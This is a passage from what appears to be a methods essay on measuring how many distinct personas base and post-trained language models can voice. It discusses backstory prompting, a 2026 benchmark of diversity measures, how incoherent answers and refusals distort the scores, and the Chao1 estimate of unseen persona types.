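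One such text is a sample of the person's conversation. Kang and colleagues gave base models Reddit prompts containing a thread's title and its comments, each labelled with the writer's user name. Each prompt ends with the name of the person whose turn is next, and includes no instructions. Software cuts the output where the model starts to write somebody else's turn. Kang and colleagues argue that such short samples are enough to bind a model to a particular person, and that researchers can then ask the model for the person's age or education. Their tests only partly support this, because the tests measured how closely the continuations matched human writing, not whether two people stayed distinct.

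A life story gives the model more detail about the persona. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) had language models respond to "Tell me about yourself" at a temperature of 1 and collected about 10,000 first-person stories. In one, a person in their sixties remembers going to school hungry while their mother spent the money on roses. The researchers kept the request simple because academic language led to answers from more educated personas.

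To simulate a survey, they put a story at the start of the prompt and asked the survey questions after it. To find out whom each story described, they asked the model demographic questions several times per story and recorded the share of each answer. The match between a story and a real respondent is the product of the shares for that respondent's traits. For example, if the respondent is a woman over 65 with a degree, and the model answers "woman" to 90% of the gender questions, "over 65" to 80% of the age questions and "graduate" to 50% of the education questions, the match is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

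On three national surveys by the Pew Research Center, the stories brought the distribution of answers up to 18% closer to the human one than other ways of prompting, and improved measures of consistency by up to 27%. One of the two matching methods allows several respondents to share a story. Sharing may be acceptable in a poll, but it would lower a count of personas, so a study of persona range should use each story only once. Moon and colleagues also added the respondent's demographics to the matched story, and these could contradict the story.

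Later work made the stories longer. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) replaces the single request with an interview of several questions and uses a language model to review the answers. It reports that base models given these stories varied more in tone, moral judgement and political leaning. *Anamnesis* (2026) offers a database of life stories and a tool for matching them to a target population.

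These methods were designed to simulate surveys, and using them to compare checkpoints also requires deciding who should write the stories. Moon and colleagues report that instruction-tuned models answered their request briefly and evasively, so if each checkpoint wrote its own stories, the comparison would mix skill at inventing people with skill at playing them. Using stories written by the base model for every checkpoint would avoid this but might favour the base model, which already assigns high probability to that kind of text. Stories by real people are the fairest choice. Moon and colleagues found too few of them in public sources for a large survey, but comparing checkpoints takes only 40.

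Long samples also contain wording that the model can copy. The earlier test for copying works here too if it uses two separate excerpts from each person's writing instead of two wordings of a description.

Every checkpoint should receive both the instruction and the life story. If the post-trained model scores higher than the base model with instructions but lower with life stories, the two differ in how a user can reach their personas, and a single ranking would hide this.

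### What the 2026 benchmark found

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested whether common diversity measures respond to known changes in diversity. They sorted 21 measures into four families, based on distances between texts, the geometry of the whole set, its distribution, or a graph that connects the texts. Their benchmark changes one of three things at a time:

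- *Variety* is the number of categories, which rises from 10 to 50.
- *Balance* is how evenly the texts are spread over 50 categories.
- *Disparity* is how different the categories are. In the least diverse set, 50 categories belong to ten broad groups, and in the most diverse set each belongs to a group of its own.

For personas, the three tests correspond roughly to the number of voices, whether one voice dominates, and how far apart the voices are. Each set contains 10,000 items, either artificial points or sentences from Wikipedia articles on different topics. A measure does well if it puts five sets in the right order, and a rank correlation of 1 means the order is entirely correct. In the table, a measure passes if its correlation averaged at least 0.9 on all three tests, with little variation between repetitions.

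| Measure | What it calculates | Artificial points | Wikipedia, average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Entropy | How even each text's distances to the others are | Passed | 0.88 |
| Cluster Inertia | Spread around the centres of clusters | Failed | 0.85 |
| Chamfer Distance | Average distance to the nearest other text | Failed | 0.82 |
| Vendi score, order 1 | Effective number of texts | Passed | 0.77 |
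| Mean Pairwise Distance | Average distance over all pairs | Passed, but not at every embedding size | About half its value on artificial points |

No measure passed on Wikipedia, and none responded to only one of the three changes. Disparity was the hardest to detect. Rényi kernel entropy, the logarithm of the order-2 Vendi score, also passed on artificial points at every embedding size and outperformed Mean Pairwise Distance on Wikipedia. Su and colleagues advise against Mean Pairwise Distance, the most common choice. If no single kind of diversity matters most, they recommend Graph Entropy, followed by the order-1 Vendi score.

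Graph Entropy can miss persona collapse because it divides each text's distances by their total before calculating the entropy. If every distance between forty personas shrank by half, the personas would be much more alike, but the score would stay the same. The benchmark doesn't test for this, because its disparity test regroups the categories instead of shrinking all the distances together.

Chamfer Distance has a different problem when each persona answers several times. A text's nearest neighbour is then usually another answer by the same persona, so the measure mostly reflects how much each persona's own answers vary.

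The results give some support to Vendi scores of order 1 and 2, but they come from single sentences about encyclopedia topics. The measures also received no category labels, so the benchmark didn't test any score that separates differences between personas from differences within them.

### Topic and incoherence

Su and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia tests with an embedding designed for style, and the measures could no longer detect differences in topic. The opposite error is more likely in persona research, where an embedding of meaning may miss differences in style. Kang and colleagues warn against using such embeddings to tell people from simulations, because they capture what someone says but tend to ignore the emotion and culture in how they say it. Running the procedure twice, once with an embedding of meaning and once with an embedding of style, would show which kind of difference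 a checkpoint has lost.

Incoherent text can also score high on diversity measures. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compared 12 such measures on sets of four sentences, some made incoherent by shuffling the words or swapping the nouns. Measures based on shared words gave high scores even to nonsense. Measures based on embeddings agreed better with ratings by GPT-4o, which matched human judgments about 81% of the time.

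Word-based measures can give misleading diversity scores for good sentences too. In one example, four near-paraphrases about a couple walking a dog scored 0.59 on a measure that rises as sentences share fewer word sequences, while four sentences with more varied content scored 0.49. An embedding-based Vendi score correctly ranked the varied sentences higher, at 2.7 compared with 1.9 for the paraphrases.

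Gibberish is less likely to distort the between-persona number than the within-persona number. Suppose 20% of a base model's answers in every persona are gibberish that resembles no other answer. Only 64% of pairs then consist of two coherent answers, so S and D both fall to 64% of their former values. The within-persona number rises by 56%, but the between-persona number doesn't change. It would change if the model produced more gibberish in some personas than in others.

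Researchers can also filter out incoherent answers. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) uses a language model as a critic to reject low-quality life stories. But a strict critic may reject unusual people along with nonsense. One real Reddit comment in the data of Kang and colleagues begins "like scout where a sniper tries to mele me", which a critic could easily mistake for a model's error. Researchers should apply the same filter to both checkpoints and to human text, and report how much it rejects from each. The human reference is still necessary because a filter won't catch fluent answers that fit no real person, which MiniMax-M2-Her's questionnaire answers seemed to be.

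### Refusals and chat format

A few refusals can greatly lower the count. Suppose a checkpoint plays 32 of 40 personas with perfectly distinct voices and answers the other eight with the same refusal. The refusal makes up a fifth of all answers and each remaining persona a fortieth, so the order-2 number is 1/(0.2² + 32 × 0.025²) ≈ 17, compared with 32 if the refusals are excluded.

A study should report the refusal rate and calculate the score with and without the refused personas. It should also compare the checkpoints on the personas that neither refused. The eight missing voices may be due to refusals rather than inability. Asking for the same person as a character in a short story, or providing a sample of their speech, might produce a voice that a direct instruction doesn't.

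The chat format can also affect the result. Post-trained models usually receive text with special markers around each turn, which a base model may never have seen. Kang and colleagues cite a finding by Yun and colleagues that structured output templates reinforce the loss of diversity. Testing both checkpoints with and without the markers gives four results. If the post-trained model's personas become more distinct without the markers, the format accounts for part of the loss. If they don't, the change in its weights is a more likely explanation.

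### Estimating how many unprompted personas are missing

The procedure so far covers assigned personas. A checkpoint also produces characters that nobody assigned, as when Moon and colleagues asked models to talk about themselves. A researcher could collect 500 responses to this kind of request, sort them by the type of person they describe, and estimate how many more types would appear in a larger sample.

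Ecologists have the same problem with species they haven't yet seen, and often use an estimate called Chao1, after the statistician Anne Chao:

estimated types = types seen + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Here f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If the 500 stories contain 40 types, 12 of them seen once and 6 seen twice, the estimate is 40 + 144/12 = 52. If many types appeared only once, there are probably others that didn't appear at all.

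The formula gives a minimum for the number of types. If a type appears λ times per sample on average, its chances of appearing zero, one or two times are about e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ/2. Adding these up over all types gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂, the numbers of types seen zero, one and two times. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, f₁² can't exceed 2 × f₀ × f₂ for these expected values, so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2 × f₂). The true number of types is higher if some are much rarer than others.

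Chao1 doesn't apply to assigned personas, because the researcher decides how often each one appears. In the procedure above, every persona answers every question five times, so no persona appears once or twice, and the frequencies contain no information about personas the researcher left out. Even if each prompt used a random description from a large collection, the estimate would depend on the collection as well as the model.

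The estimate also depends on how alike two stories must be to count as the same type. This invented example sorts the same 500 stories in three ways:

| Similarity required | Types seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Medium | 40 | 12 | 6 | 52 |
| High | 180 | 110 | 30 | 382 |

With a high threshold, small differences in wording split one type of person into several, many of which appear only once. Both checkpoints therefore need the same threshold, and a ranking is convincing only if it holds over a range of thresholds. Incoherent stories also add types that appear only once, because each looks like a new type. If four of the 12 types seen once were gibberish, removing them would lower the estimate from 52 to 41.

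An estimate may also be low because some characters are rare. A character that appears once in 10,000 stories has only a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of 500 stories.
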